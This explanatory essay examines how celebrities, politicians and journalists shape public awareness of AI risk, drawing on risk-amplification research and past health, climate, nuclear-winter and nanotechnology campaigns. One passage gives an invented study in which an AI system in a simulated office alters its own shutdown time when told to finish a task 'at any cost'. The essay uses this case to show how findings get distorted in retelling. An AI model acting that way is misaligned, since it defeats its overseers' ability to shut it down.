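# Public figures and AI risk: how celebrities, journalists and politicians shape awareness, and how to brief them accurately

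## How statements about AI risk pass from researchers to the public

AI risk is the possibility of harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes harms that already occur, such as fraud with cloned voices or biased hiring software, and harms that researchers anticipate, up to a loss of human control over AI. Extinction risk is the narrower possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. It does not include mass unemployment or a serious cyberattack, though either would be grave. Much of the argument about extinction concerns superintelligence, AI that would greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

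Few people read the research on AI risk. Most hear about it from a film star, a senator, a newsreader or a YouTuber, who usually heard about it from somebody else. The messenger is the person an audience hears a claim from, and the source is whoever established the claim. Claims often pass from source to messenger through a briefing, which is a prepared explanation that an official body, a company or a campaign group gives to an influential person. Sometimes they pass through an open statement, a short public text signed by named people.

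### Who counts as a public figure

A public figure is someone whose fame or office gives their statements a large audience, whether or not they know the subject. Ministers are public figures, and so are creators, who make videos or posts for a large online following and are sometimes paid by sponsors to do so.

The public figures often called "non-experts" on AI risk have very different backgrounds. Stephen Hawking, a theoretical physicist who worked on black holes, could judge scientific evidence better than almost anyone in his audience but had done no research on machine learning. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later started a rival, xAI. He sees results that outsiders do not, and he stands to gain or lose money from how regulators treat the industry. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades researching neural networks, the technique underlying today's systems, and became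 widely known to the public after he left Google in 2023 and began to speak about the dangers of AI. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, an actor and filmmaker who has campaigned on AI, has done no technical research but knows first-hand how studios hire, record and pay performers.

It makes more sense to judge expertise claim by claim than person by person. Hinton is an authority on how a network learns, but a well-informed citizen on what governments will do about unemployment. Gordon-Levitt may be a better guide than Hinton to a contract clause about digital copies of actors. Listeners need to know about Musk's stake to weigh his warnings, though it does not make them false.

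### What a prominent voice can do

News coverage can influence which subjects the public considers important. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, asked 100 uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, and compared the answers with the content of the news those voters used. They hypothesized that the media may have little effect on the direction or strength of people's attitudes but still determine which issues feel important. They quoted an earlier writer, Cohen, who called the press "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". A match between news coverage and voters' concerns does not by itself show that the coverage caused the concerns, since editors also respond to what interests their readers. A famous person can affect coverage by giving a newsroom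 a reason to run a story it would otherwise have ignored.

A prominent speaker can also frame the subject. *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, a teaching page at Willamette University, reproduces the communication scholar Robert Entman's definition of framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. For example, three people could accurately describe a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice, yet frame the case differently. A senator may present it as a defective product, which points towards liability law. A researcher may present it as evidence that developers cannot control what they train, which points towards slower development. A founder may call it a temporary problem with a new product.

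People also form opinions from elite cues, which are signals from politicians or other prominent people that serve as shortcuts. For example, a voter with no view on AI licensing may oppose it after learning that her party's leader does. Political scientists disagree about whether the voter gets real information from such a cue or only learns which side she is on. They also mostly study politicians, so their results may not carry over to celebrities. Levendusky, of the University of Pennsylvania, restricts the word "elites" to elected officials with some control over policy, which excludes actors and podcasters. Bullock (2011), in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, ran two experiments and concluded that people rarely have any information about a policy, but that when they do, it seems to affect their attitudes at least as much as cues from party elites. So anyone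 who briefs a politician has reason to get the policy's content across along with the endorsement.

Finally, a prominent person can raise or lower the public's sense of danger, and there is a separate body of research on this effect.

### The social amplification of risk

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues sought to explain why some hazards that technical experts rate as minor provoke strong public concern. Borrowing from communications engineering, they described information about a danger as a signal that passes through "amplification stations", including the scientists who assess the risk, public agencies, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders and circles of friends. Each station takes in only part of what reaches it, interprets that part, attaches values to it and sends out a new message. Stations can weaken a signal as well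 as strengthen it. The paper's examples of dangers that the public took too lightly were indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and a carcinogenic mould toxin in peanut butter.

The paper lists features of information that tend to strengthen the signal. One is the volume of reports, whether or not they are accurate. Others are dramatisation and the images a word calls up, such as mushroom clouds for nuclear energy. Dispute among experts tends to make the public doubt that anyone understands the hazard, and to increase concern about hazards people already fear. The paper's remarks on sources bear directly on Hawking and Hinton. A message from an independent scientist or a group of Nobel laureates may well command attention and pass as credible, and a prestigious source can make up for trivial facts, at least in the short run.

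The effects of media attention can fade unevenly. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* cites a study of genetically modified food by Frewer, Miles and Marsh, in which media attention to worrying but unpublished findings made the public see more risk and less benefit. As coverage declined, the perceived risk appeared to fall back, but the perceived benefit stayed low for at least a year.

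*The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (Neri and Cozman, 2020) applied the framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. It traced the public image of AI as an existential danger to experts' public statements from late 2014 on, since no disaster had occurred that could account for it. This makes AI unusual. People near Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, were reacting to an accident there in 1979, whereas early public concern about AI, on this account, came mostly from what experts said. The quality of those statements therefore matters more.

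Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, insist that the framework is "a conceptual framework and not a theory", although writers often call it one. They also report the complaint that it can't be tested and only describes cases afterwards. The scholar Steve Rayner objected that the framework treats the experts' estimate as correct and everything the public adds as error. The 1988 paper denied that any "true" risk stands opposed to a socially distorted one, but anyone judging a celebrity's warning could still make the mistake Rayner described. To avoid it, one can define distortion narrowly, as a change in a claim's content, in either direction, between its source and its repetition. One can then judge whether a senator overstated a study or played it down without having to know how dangerous AI is.

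### Awareness, understanding and support

Suppose an actor posts a video about criminals who clone a relative's voice and call to ask for money. Viewers gain awareness if they learn that this fraud exists. They have understanding if they can also explain that a short recording may be enough to copy a voice, and that calling the relative back on a known number is a sensible check. They show support for a policy if they want a law requiring banks to delay suspicious transfers.

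People can have awareness, understanding or support without having all three. Someone may support the law after hearing only the actor's name, and someone else may fully understand the fraud but think the law useless. Counting a campaign's views measures exposure, which is at most a rough proxy for awareness and doesn't show whether people understand the issue or support the law.

### The chain and the five questions

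In the simplest case, researchers publish a study about AI, and a press office or campaign group condenses it into a press release or briefing. A public figure repeats the condensed version, a journalist reports what the public figure said, and the audience remembers some of the report. Real cases skip steps or follow a different order, and when Hinton describes his own research, he is both the researcher and the public figure. Selection can also begin before a study is published. Kasperson and colleagues describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the pesticide ethylene dibromide in 1984, when the public was anxious about food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source, so politicians and reporters heard from the start about contaminated food and water but not about exposure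 through the air.

Five questions, put at every step, show whether a claim has kept its content:

- Who found it? (Which researchers, and who employs or pays them.)
- Under what conditions? (Which system, in what setting, with what instructions.)
- How often? (The number of cases, and out of how many.)
- With what certainty? (Including what the researchers say they do not know.)
- What follows from it? (And whether the researchers draw that conclusion or the speaker does.)

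A repeated statement is accurate if the answers it gives to the five questions match those in the source. A thirty-second clip can't cover all five, but omitting one is an error only if the wording encourages listeners to assume a wrong answer.

In an invented example, four university researchers place one AI system in a simulated office, where it can read and send email. They tell it to finish a report "at any cost", and it receives an email saying that an administrator will shut it down at noon. The system changes the shutdown time in 12 of 200 runs, and in 1 of 200 when the researchers remove the words "at any cost". They write that they cannot tell whether the system would do this in ordinary use, and recommend that developers run such tests before releasing a product.

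| Step | Wording | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Study | "In a simulated office, one system with instructions to finish 'at any cost' changed its shutdown time in 12 of 200 runs. We do not know whether this would occur in ordinary use." | Nothing yet |
| Press release | "University researchers find that an AI system interfered with its own shutdown in 6 per cent of tests." | The conditions: the simulation, the instruction, the 1 in 200 without it |
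| Public figure | "Scientists have proved that AI stops us from turning it off." | How often, and with what certainty |
| News report | "AI already blocks its off switch, warns film star, who demands a ban" | Who found it, and what the researchers thought should follow |
| Audience | "They can't switch it off any more." | Everything: this is a new claim |

The misunderstanding in the table begins with the phrase "6 per cent of tests", which leads readers to imagine ordinary use. Each later speaker then relies on the previous speaker's statement instead of the study. None of the speakers lies. The press officer's figure is correct, and the reporter quotes the film star fairly.

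The same study can also be understated as it passes to the public. A company's briefing might read "The system shut down normally in 94 per cent of runs, and the exceptions came from an artificial prompt." The company's founder then tells an interviewer that tests have shown the off switch works, and the resulting headline is that fears of rogue AI are overblown. Again, the conditions, the frequency and the uncertainty have been lost, along with the recommendation to test.

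### What experiments show about retelling

Two laboratory studies have measured this kind of loss among ordinary people, though not among press officers or reporters. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) gave the first person in each chain media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. That person talked to a second, who talked to a third, and so on, in 15 chains of up to ten people. In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next position and three reached the last, all altered. Seven new pieces appeared along the way, and two of them remained at the end. The messages also became less alike across chains. On average, 53 per cent of the items in one chain's first message were missing from another's, and by the tenth position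 the figure was 87 per cent.

The sense of danger lasted better than the facts did. Negative statements about triclosan died out more slowly than positive ones, and listeners moved towards the tone of what they heard. The researchers describe that movement with a simple equation:

new view = old view + *s* × (tone of message − old view)

Views run from 0 (no risk) to 1 (high risk). The tone is the share of negative statements among all positive and negative ones. The listener's openness to influence, *s*, was estimated at 0.45. Someone at 0.40 who hears a message that is 80 per cent negative moves to 0.40 + 0.45 × (0.80 − 0.40), or 0.58. Speakers slanted the message towards their own opinion, but the correlation was weak (0.25), so a speaker's opinion was a poor guide to how they would change the message.

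Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested the same idea with written messages and 154 volunteers, and compared two topics. Seven chains of volunteers passed on messages about nuclear energy and seven about food additives. Psychologists class nuclear energy as a "dread risk", meaning one that is uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. Every chain started from articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Over the whole experiment, 74 per cent of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, against 65 per cent for additives, and only the nuclear messages grew reliably more negative from person to person. Extinction by AI closely fits the description of a dread risk, but neither study tested messages about AI.

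Jagiello and Hills also tested a remedy. In half of the branches, they gave the sixth person the original balanced articles again, alongside the fifth person's message. The rate of distortion was 20 per cent in these branches, compared with 61 per cent in those without the articles. Messages about nuclear energy stayed about as negative as before, although with seven chains the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. People preparing briefings can therefore help messengers keep the facts accurate by giving them the original source, but this may do little to reduce the alarm they have already absorbed.

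### The range of expert opinion

Certainty is hardest to judge for AI risk as a whole, because experts disagree, and in different ways about different harms. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared AI experts with US adults, using 2024 Pew Research Center surveys. Of the experts, 47 per cent were more excited than concerned about AI's growing use in daily life and 15 per cent were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11 per cent were more excited and 51 per cent more concerned. Job losses worried 25 per cent of experts a great deal, compared with 56 per cent of the public. The shares were close for inaccurate information from AI (70 and 66 per cent) and equal for bias (55 per cent each). *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) also found that experts see less risk and more usefulness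 in AI than the public does. PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* reports on what appears to be the same study, with a sample of 119 academic specialists and 1,110 members of the German public.

AI experts disagree with one another. In the Pew survey, 60 per cent of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, against 39 per cent of those in private business, and male experts were far more often excited than female ones (53 against 30 per cent). These questions concern everyday uses, but experts also disagree about extinction. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the same line of work. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could end humanity, while LeCun has dismissed the idea. An actor who says that "experts believe AI will kill us"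 therefore misreports the field, as does a founder who says that no serious scientist worries about it. Reporting the disagreement can itself heighten alarm, but a briefing that omits it misstates how much certainty there is in the field.

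## What earlier campaigns with famous supporters achieved

The best evidence on whether famous supporters help a campaign comes from medicine, because clinics and insurers keep dated records of what people did after an appeal. Campaigns on climate, nuclear war and nanotechnology left thinner records, but their subjects are closer to AI because the dangers lay partly in the future and people could not avoid them by seeing a doctor.

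A rise in screening or searching after a celebrity speaks might have happened anyway. Good studies therefore compare it with a baseline, such as the same weeks a year earlier, a behaviour the celebrity did not mention, or people who by chance missed the message.

### Cancer screening

In March 2000 Katie Couric, a presenter of the American breakfast programme *Today*, had a colonoscopy on air. Her husband had died of colon cancer at 42, and the examination was the main item in a week of segments urging viewers to get screened. Peter Cram and colleagues checked two sets of records, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Celebrity spokespersons can have a substantial impact on cancer screening rates*. Among 400 specialists who pooled their data, the average rose from 15 colonoscopies a month per doctor to 18. Among 44,000 adults in a managed care plan, the monthly rate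 rose from 1.3 per 1,000 members in the 14 months before the broadcasts to 1.8 in the nine months after, or about 200 extra examinations over those nine months.

Mammograms and prostate tests did not increase among the same members, so general enthusiasm for screening cannot explain the rise. Something else specific to colon cancer might explain it, since March 2000 was also the first National Colorectal Cancer Awareness Month in the United States, and Couric's series was only the most visible part of it.

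The British reality television star Jade Goody learned in 2008 that she had cervical cancer, and died of it in March 2009. More than 400,000 extra women in England attended cervical screening between mid-2008 and mid-2009, according to *The Angelina Jolie effect*, a paper on celebrity and cancer services. Women close to Goody in age or circumstances responded most. In a survey of 890 people, 40 per cent of the women said her story had influenced their decisions about screening.

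A celebrity can prompt a large response that does little good. After the singer Kylie Minogue announced in her thirties that she had breast cancer, mammography bookings rose by 40 per cent in four Australian states, according to the review *Biological, psychological and social processes that explain celebrities' influence*. Hilda Bastian, writing in PLOS Blogs' *The Angelina Effect and the Mixed Blessing of Celebrities and Risk Awareness*, reports that biopsies among Australian women aged 25 to 44 also surged for a few months, but breast cancer diagnoses did not. Most of these women were too young to benefit from screening, and Bastian concludes that on balance the publicity probably did them more harm than good. Even accurate coverage could have had this effect, because Minogue's age drew in women of her own age.

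### Angelina Jolie and the BRCA genes

On 14 May 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that she had an inherited mutation in the BRCA1 gene that greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. She had had both breasts removed as a precaution, and she encouraged other women, especially those with a family history of these cancers, to consult experts and make their own choices. Researchers have studied the response to her article more closely than the response to almost any other celebrity announcement, and awareness, understanding, testing and surgery each changed in different ways.

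Attention rose at once but did not last. Boston University reported that the National Cancer Institute's fact sheet on preventive mastectomy had 69,000 page views that day, compared with 87 a week earlier. A study of Google searches, summarised by PLOS Blogs, found that volumes were back to normal by the beginning of the second week.

Three weeks after the article, Dina Borzekowski and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 American adults. Three out of four knew about the operation, according to Newswise's *Awareness of Angelina Jolie's Preventive Mastectomy Not Linked to Greater Knowledge*, and nearly half of those could recall the estimate of Jolie's cancer risk. Fewer than one in ten of the people who recalled it had the information to compare it with the risk of a woman without the mutation. About half of those who knew the story wrongly thought that having no family history of cancer put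 a person at below-average risk. Most worryingly, among people with an affected close relative, 39 per cent of those who had heard of Jolie's operation rated their own risk as above average, compared with 59 per cent of those who had not. A single survey cannot prove that the story caused the confusion, since people who follow celebrity news may have already differed from others in what they knew, but this one shows that many people knew the story without understanding the risk.

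Jolie's article was accurate, and said that inherited mutations cause only a fraction of breast cancers. But only 3.4 per cent of the people who knew her story had read the article. Most had heard the story from television news or an entertainment programme. Kalina Kamenova and colleagues, whose work Bastian also describes, examined 103 pieces in leading British, American and Canadian newspapers and found that the writers overlooked how rare her situation was. Most readers needed to know this to apply the story to themselves.

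*Do celebrity endorsements matter?* (Desai and Jena, 2016) measured BRCA testing using the insurance claims of 9.5 million American women aged 18 to 64. The rate rose from 0.71 tests per 100,000 women a day in the 15 working days before Jolie's article to 1.13 in the 15 working days after it. Over the same weeks of 2012, it fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Subtracting the 2012 change from the 2013 change gives a net increase of 0.45 tests per 100,000 women a day, or 64 per cent. This assumes that without Jolie's article, testing in 2013 would have followed the 2012 pattern, which is reasonable over six weeks.

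The article's effect on surgery is harder to interpret. Desai and Jena found no change in overall mastectomy rates in the following months, and among women who had a BRCA test, the share who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from 10 to 7 per cent. They inferred that the article had brought in many women who were unlikely to carry a mutation. Liede, Cai and colleagues (2018), several of whom worked for the drug company Amgen, objected in *Risk-reducing mastectomy rates in the US* that the earlier analysis covered too few months and mixed preventive operations with cancer treatment. Using the same database from 1997 to 2016, they stopped counting each woman once she was diagnosed with breast or ovarian cancer, and found that preventive mastectomies grew by 0.2 per cent a month before the article and 0.9 per cent a month after it.

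That faster growth appeared among women without a BRCA test on record, not among those with one, for whom Jolie's reasoning was most relevant. However, Liede and colleagues counted anyone tested within 30 days of surgery as untested, so some women in the untested group may have had a test. When the researchers also left out women with very early, non-invasive tumours, the change in growth was no longer statistically significant.

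The rise in testing is well established, but the effect on surgery is still disputed. Studies of individual clinics tend to find an increase in preventive surgery. *Longer term effects of the Angelina Jolie effect* (Evans, Wisely and colleagues, 2015) reported an increase among high-risk women in Manchester. A second paper, *The Angelina Jolie effect*, followed 386 women with cancer in one breast. The share who also had the healthy breast removed rose from 23.9 per cent before Jolie's announcement to 50.0 per cent after it. But the "before" group went back to 1987, and such operations had tripled over two decades for many reasons, so part of the difference reflects a trend that was already under way. A recent German study, *Risk of Breast and Ovarian Cancer After Prophylactic Mastectomy and Salpingo‐Oophorectomy*, lists published findings on both sides.

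### A randomised experiment in Indonesia

All of these studies began after a celebrity had chosen to speak. In 2015 and 2016, economists instead randomised who spoke and when. Working with an Indonesian government envoy, they recruited 46 celebrities and organisations with 7.8 million Twitter followers between them. Each agreed to let the researchers send up to 33 messages promoting vaccination from their account. The Ministry of Health approved the texts, and the researchers chose the wording and dates at random.

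They wanted to separate a celebrity's reach from any persuasive effect of the celebrity's name, and Twitter at the time made this possible. Suppose Sari follows a singer and Budi follows Sari. If the singer writes a message and Sari retweets it, Budi sees both the singer's name and Sari's. If the singer only retweets an ordinary user's message and Sari passes that on, Budi sees the ordinary user's name and Sari's, and doesn't know the singer was involved. Any difference between the two cases in how people in Budi's position respond is the effect of the name alone.

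One objection is that Sari may choose what to pass on based on who wrote it. Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019) checked this in *When Celebrities Speak*, the first draft of the study, using cases where the person in the middle was also a participant whose retweets they controlled. They got similar results.

The published version of *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that users were 72 per cent more likely to like or pass on a message with the celebrity's name on it. About two thirds of that effect came from the celebrity having written the message rather than passed on someone else's. Naming a medical source cut retweets by 27 per cent, which is a problem for anyone who wants claims to spread with their evidence attached. However, the experiment did not measure whether people who saw the source understood the claim better.

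In the 2019 draft, repetition made people more likely to pass the message on, but the effect levelled off after three sources. People who received the message from two sources were twice as likely to pass it on as those who received it from one, and those who received it from three were two and a half times as likely.

To test whether the messages changed people's beliefs, the researchers telephoned followers after half of the celebrities had posted and before the other half began. J-PAL's *Celebrity Twitter endorsement for an immunization public health campaign in Indonesia* gives the number of respondents as 2,441. For every 15 or so additional campaign messages in a person's feed over about a month, Alatas and colleagues found a 20 per cent higher chance of knowing the campaign's hashtag and a 12 per cent higher chance of knowing that the vaccines were made in Indonesia, the latter from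 a base of 58 per cent. The vaccines' origin mattered because Muslims in Indonesia know domestic vaccines to be halal. Three other facts covered by the campaign, whose wording a ministry had approved, were no better known. The researchers called the evidence on beliefs "suggestive", which is about right. They detected no effect on whether respondents had their own children vaccinated, but few respondents would have had a child due for a vaccine during those months, and the survey was too small to exclude a substantial effect.

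### A speech, a film and a law on climate change

Leonardo DiCaprio used his Oscar acceptance speech on 28 February 2016 to call climate change "the most urgent threat facing our entire species". *Big Data Sensors of Organic Advocacy* (Leas, Althouse and colleagues, 2016) compared the number of tweets, searches and news articles about the subject with a forecast, based on past data, of what they would have been without the speech. Tweets were 636 per cent above the forecast that day, a bigger jump than on Earth Day or on an average day of the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. Searches for "climate change" were 261 per cent above the forecast on the day, 78 per cent the day after and 39 per cent four days later. News coverage was an estimated 54 per cent above the forecast, but the margin of error ran from a steep fall to a tripling, so it may not have risen at all.

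Searches for "hottest year", which DiCaprio had mentioned, rose more than fourfold, while searches for "electric car", which he had not mentioned, did not change. A speaker's choice of words therefore strongly affects what the audience looks up. But the extra searches for the two main terms came to only about 320,000 worldwide, when 34.5 million people had watched the ceremony live. Leas and colleagues had no data on opinions and left open whether such a speech changes them.

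DiCaprio was right that 2015 had been the hottest year on record. His story that the crew of *The Revenant* had to travel to the tip of South America to find snow was weaker evidence, because we can learn little about the global climate from one mild season in western Canada. Listeners could easily have taken the story as proof, though he offered it as an illustration.

In the 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, the former US vice-president Al Gore lectures on global warming. The psychologist Jessica Nolan reported in 2010 that people who had just watched it knew more about the causes of warming, were more concerned and were more willing to reduce their own emissions. Her second study suggested that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action. The economist Grant Jacobsen studied purchases of carbon offsets, which are voluntary payments to cancel out one's emissions. In the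 two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50 per cent in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to areas further away. He found little evidence that the new buyers bought offsets again a year later.

In 2007 a High Court judge in London ruled that English schools could show the film, with guidance notes for teachers. He held that its main scientific claims were well founded but listed nine statements that departed from mainstream opinion. The best known concerned a rise in sea level of about six metres, which the film illustrates with flooded cities. Scientists thought ice loss on that scale was possible, but over millennia, and the film did not indicate that timescale.

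The strongest claim that a famous supporter helped to change a law comes from Britain. In May 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth and Thom Yorke, Radiohead's singer, launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a law that would bind governments to annual emissions cuts. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, 64 per cent of the House of Commons, signed a motion of support. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008. The campaign's figures appear in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza, who belongs to a community that works with an AI campaign group and uses the Big Ask as a benchmark for that group.

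No comparison can separate Yorke's contribution from the campaign's other advantages. Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff and the support of a coalition of more than a hundred organisations. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, was competing with the Labour government for environmentally minded voters, and an official review by the economist Nicholas Stern had just put the cost of inaction in terms a finance ministry could use. Yorke probably helped most at the start, when the campaign needed an audience for its demand for an unfamiliar kind of law. The campaign then gave that audience a single task, writing to a named person about a specific bill.

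### When the messenger belongs to a party

In Britain the main parties competed to be greener. In the United States, where the best-known messenger on climate was Al Gore, the Democratic candidate for president in 2000, opinion split by party. In Gallup's 1997 polls, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans said so.

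The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula attribute much of the split to cues from political elites. They counted who spoke in decades of American news coverage of climate change and found that politicians made up a growing share. Democrats appeared often and said clearly that the problem was real and serious, while Republicans appeared less and for years sent mixed signals. Republican voters' doubts tended to grow after Democratic messages became more frequent. Merkley and Stecula interpret this as a backlash in which Republican voters learned from Gore and his colleagues that climate was a Democratic cause, and moved away from it without needing Republican leaders to tell them to.

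The rival explanation is that organised groups spread doubt about climate science. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced how a small number of well-connected scientists, working with conservative think tanks, disputed the evidence on tobacco, acid rain and the ozone hole, and then on the climate. The sociologist Justin Farrell later analysed about 40,000 texts from organisations that opposed action on climate change, and found that those with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarising material. On this account, Republican voters were responding to a well-financed case against the science rather than to Gore, and reporters helped it spread by giving both sides equal time although the evidence was stronger on one.

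The two sides disagree mainly about how doubt reached voters. Merkley and Stecula found that organised sceptics made up only a small part of mainstream coverage, which is evidence against the idea that most people got their doubts directly from these sceptics. But counting news reports misses what think tanks told members of Congress in private and what talk-radio hosts told their listeners. If sceptics persuaded Republican politicians, who then persuaded their voters, organised doubt and party cues were two steps in the same process. The order of events is also weaker evidence than an experiment, because Democrats spoke up most when climate legislation was under debate, and the legislation itself gave opponents reasons to object.

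The polls don't fully fit either account. The gap between the parties widened between 1997 and 2008 mostly because Democrats became more convinced, as one would expect if Gore's message worked on his own side. His critics are right that he was a divisive messenger, but he was also an effective one for a large part of the public. Gore seems to have recognised the problem. In 2008 his campaign group ran a television advertisement in which the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the Republican Newt Gingrich sat together on a sofa and agreed that the country should act on climate change. By 2011 supporting the cause hurt Republicans within their own party, and Gingrich, who was seeking its presidential nomination, called the advertisement one of the most foolish things he had done in years.

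### Nuclear winter and the oil fires of Kuwait

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who had presented the television series *Cosmos*, was both a celebrity and a researcher on planetary atmospheres. On 30 October 1983 he warned in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States, that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war could block out sunlight and freeze land far from any battlefield. The scientific paper behind the warning, which he wrote with four colleagues, did not appear in *Science* until 23 December. Other scientists had examined a draft at a closed meeting that spring, but for nearly two months *Parade* readers had no published study to compare with the article.

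The five researchers estimated in the paper that temperatures on land could fall to between −15 and −25 °C after a 5,000-megaton nuclear war. Their one-dimensional model calculated how smoke would change temperatures at different heights in a single column of air. It left out winds and most of the moderating effect of the oceans. The researchers acknowledged this in the paper, and ran dozens of scenarios because they didn't know how much smoke a war would produce. Biologists, joined by Sagan, wrote in a companion paper that human extinction could not be ruled out.

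Models that included winds and oceans soon produced milder results. In 1986 the atmospheric scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the most apocalyptic conclusions had become extremely improbable, though they still expected enough cooling to damage harvests in countries far from the war. But in 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model and found that a full-scale war would still bring freezing summers to major farming regions, with effects lasting for years. Researchers still disagree about the amount of smoke. Notably, a group at the Los Alamos National Laboratory expects much less of it to reach the upper atmosphere in a smaller war than Robock's collaborators do.

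Sagan did not misstate the science of 1983, but his article in *Parade* conveyed less of the uncertainty about the size of the effect than the paper in *Science* did. The mechanism he described has held up, while estimates of the effect's size have changed several times. In *Foreign Affairs* he added his own conclusion, that there was a rough threshold for climatic catastrophe and the superpowers should cut their arsenals below it. That conclusion depended on the most uncertain number in the research, so every revision of the number weakened his demand for cuts.

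Nobody can say how far Carl Sagan changed public opinion. Three weeks after his *Parade* article on nuclear winter, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and no survey can separate the effects of the two. Mikhail Gorbachev said years later that the research on nuclear winter had influenced him, but he was recalling one motive among many.

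A warning Sagan gave in 1991 hurt his campaign about nuclear winter. As war over Kuwait approached, he said that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to spread across southern Asia and threaten its harvests. Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened skies over the Gulf at midday and lowered temperatures there by several degrees, but most of it stayed in the lower atmosphere, where rain washed it out, and Asia's harvests were unaffected. Sagan had said only that the harm was possible, but audiences remembered his warning as a prediction. He later listed it among his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*. By then opponents had been citing Kuwait for years as proof that nuclear winter was wrong too, though burning oil wells in a desert are a poor test of what burning cities would do.

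### Prince Charles and "grey goo"

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at the scale of millionths of a millimetre. The engineer Eric Drexler imagined in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tiny machines might copy themselves without limit and consume everything living, an outcome that became known as "grey goo". In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles, then heir to the throne, was worried about nanotechnology and had taken an interest in a critical report by the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation. The headlines were about grey goo. When the prince wrote about nanotechnology himself in July 2004, he said that he did not believe in such self-replicating robots and did not think he had ever used the expression "grey goo". He was concerned that companies might sell new materials before anyone had established whether they were safe.

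In June 2003 the British government had asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. They published their report in the same month as the prince's article. The academies dismissed grey goo as no concern for the foreseeable future, but took seriously the risk that loose nanoparticles, which can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, might be toxic. They recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals and that industry avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known. In a survey the academies commissioned, only 29 per cent of British adults said they had heard of nanotechnology, and 19 per cent could offer any definition of it.

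By the prince's own account, the distortion came from reporters, who attached the most dramatic idea in nanotechnology to the best-known person who had mentioned the field. If their reports had been right, this would have been the only case here in which a famous person adopted a claim with almost no scientific support. Scientists feared that the story would turn the public against the whole field, which does not seem to have happened. It may even have hastened a useful inquiry, though ministers had other reasons to want one. But the academies had to spend part of their effort on a danger they thought negligible, and the public heard about the practical question of nanoparticles only after the dramatic scenario. In 2004 Drexler himself played down that scenario and said he regretted the phrase.

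### What the successes had in common, and what AI risk lacks

The campaigns with the clearest effects asked people to do something simple. A viewer of Couric's series could book an appointment, and a supporter of the Big Ask could post a letter. Some AI risks also allow a simple response. For example, people who hear about voice-cloning fraud can agree on a password with their relatives that evening. No comparable step protects anyone from a loss of control over AI. The closest is writing to a politician, which the Big Ask suggests can work when supporters ask for one specific law. AI campaigners do not agree on one, and the experts they cite disagree about whether the danger is real.

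Couric, Goody and Jolie also had an obvious link to their subject. Fame seems to do much less without one. PsyPost's *Celebrity promotion of charities largely ineffective, says research* describes two British surveys, each of more than 1,000 people, in which 66 per cent could not connect any celebrity with any of seven well-known charities. An actor whose voice a company has copied, or a parent whose child a chatbot has harmed, has such a link to the present harms of AI. Nobody has one to extinction risk, because nobody has lived through an extinction. The closest substitute is a researcher who helped to build the technology and now regrets it, which gives the audience a reason to listen but no personal experience to recognise.

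Repetition is the condition that AI risk could most easily meet, because the subject is so often in the news. In Indonesia, though, people heard one message several times, drawn from texts that a health ministry had checked. Couric could also point to an established recommendation to start screening at 50. Someone who hears three celebrities talk about AI may hear about lost jobs, deepfakes and the end of humanity, and these probably don't work as repetitions of one message.

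AI risk also lacks a result that people can check. A colonoscopy either finds a growth or doesn't, and a doctor can tell a frightened woman of 30 that she does not need a mammogram. Sagan had no such way to check or correct fears of nuclear winter, and events in Kuwait provided only a rough test of a different claim. A public figure who attaches a date or a dramatic near-term forecast to AI risk takes the same gamble as Sagan, and if the forecast fails, the researchers whose work lies behind the warning lose credibility too.

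## What prominent voices have changed in public views of AI since 2014

Researchers have compared the dates when famous people spoke about AI with counts of tweets and newspaper articles and with opinion polls. Nobody has randomised warnings about AI, as economists in Indonesia did with messages about vaccines.

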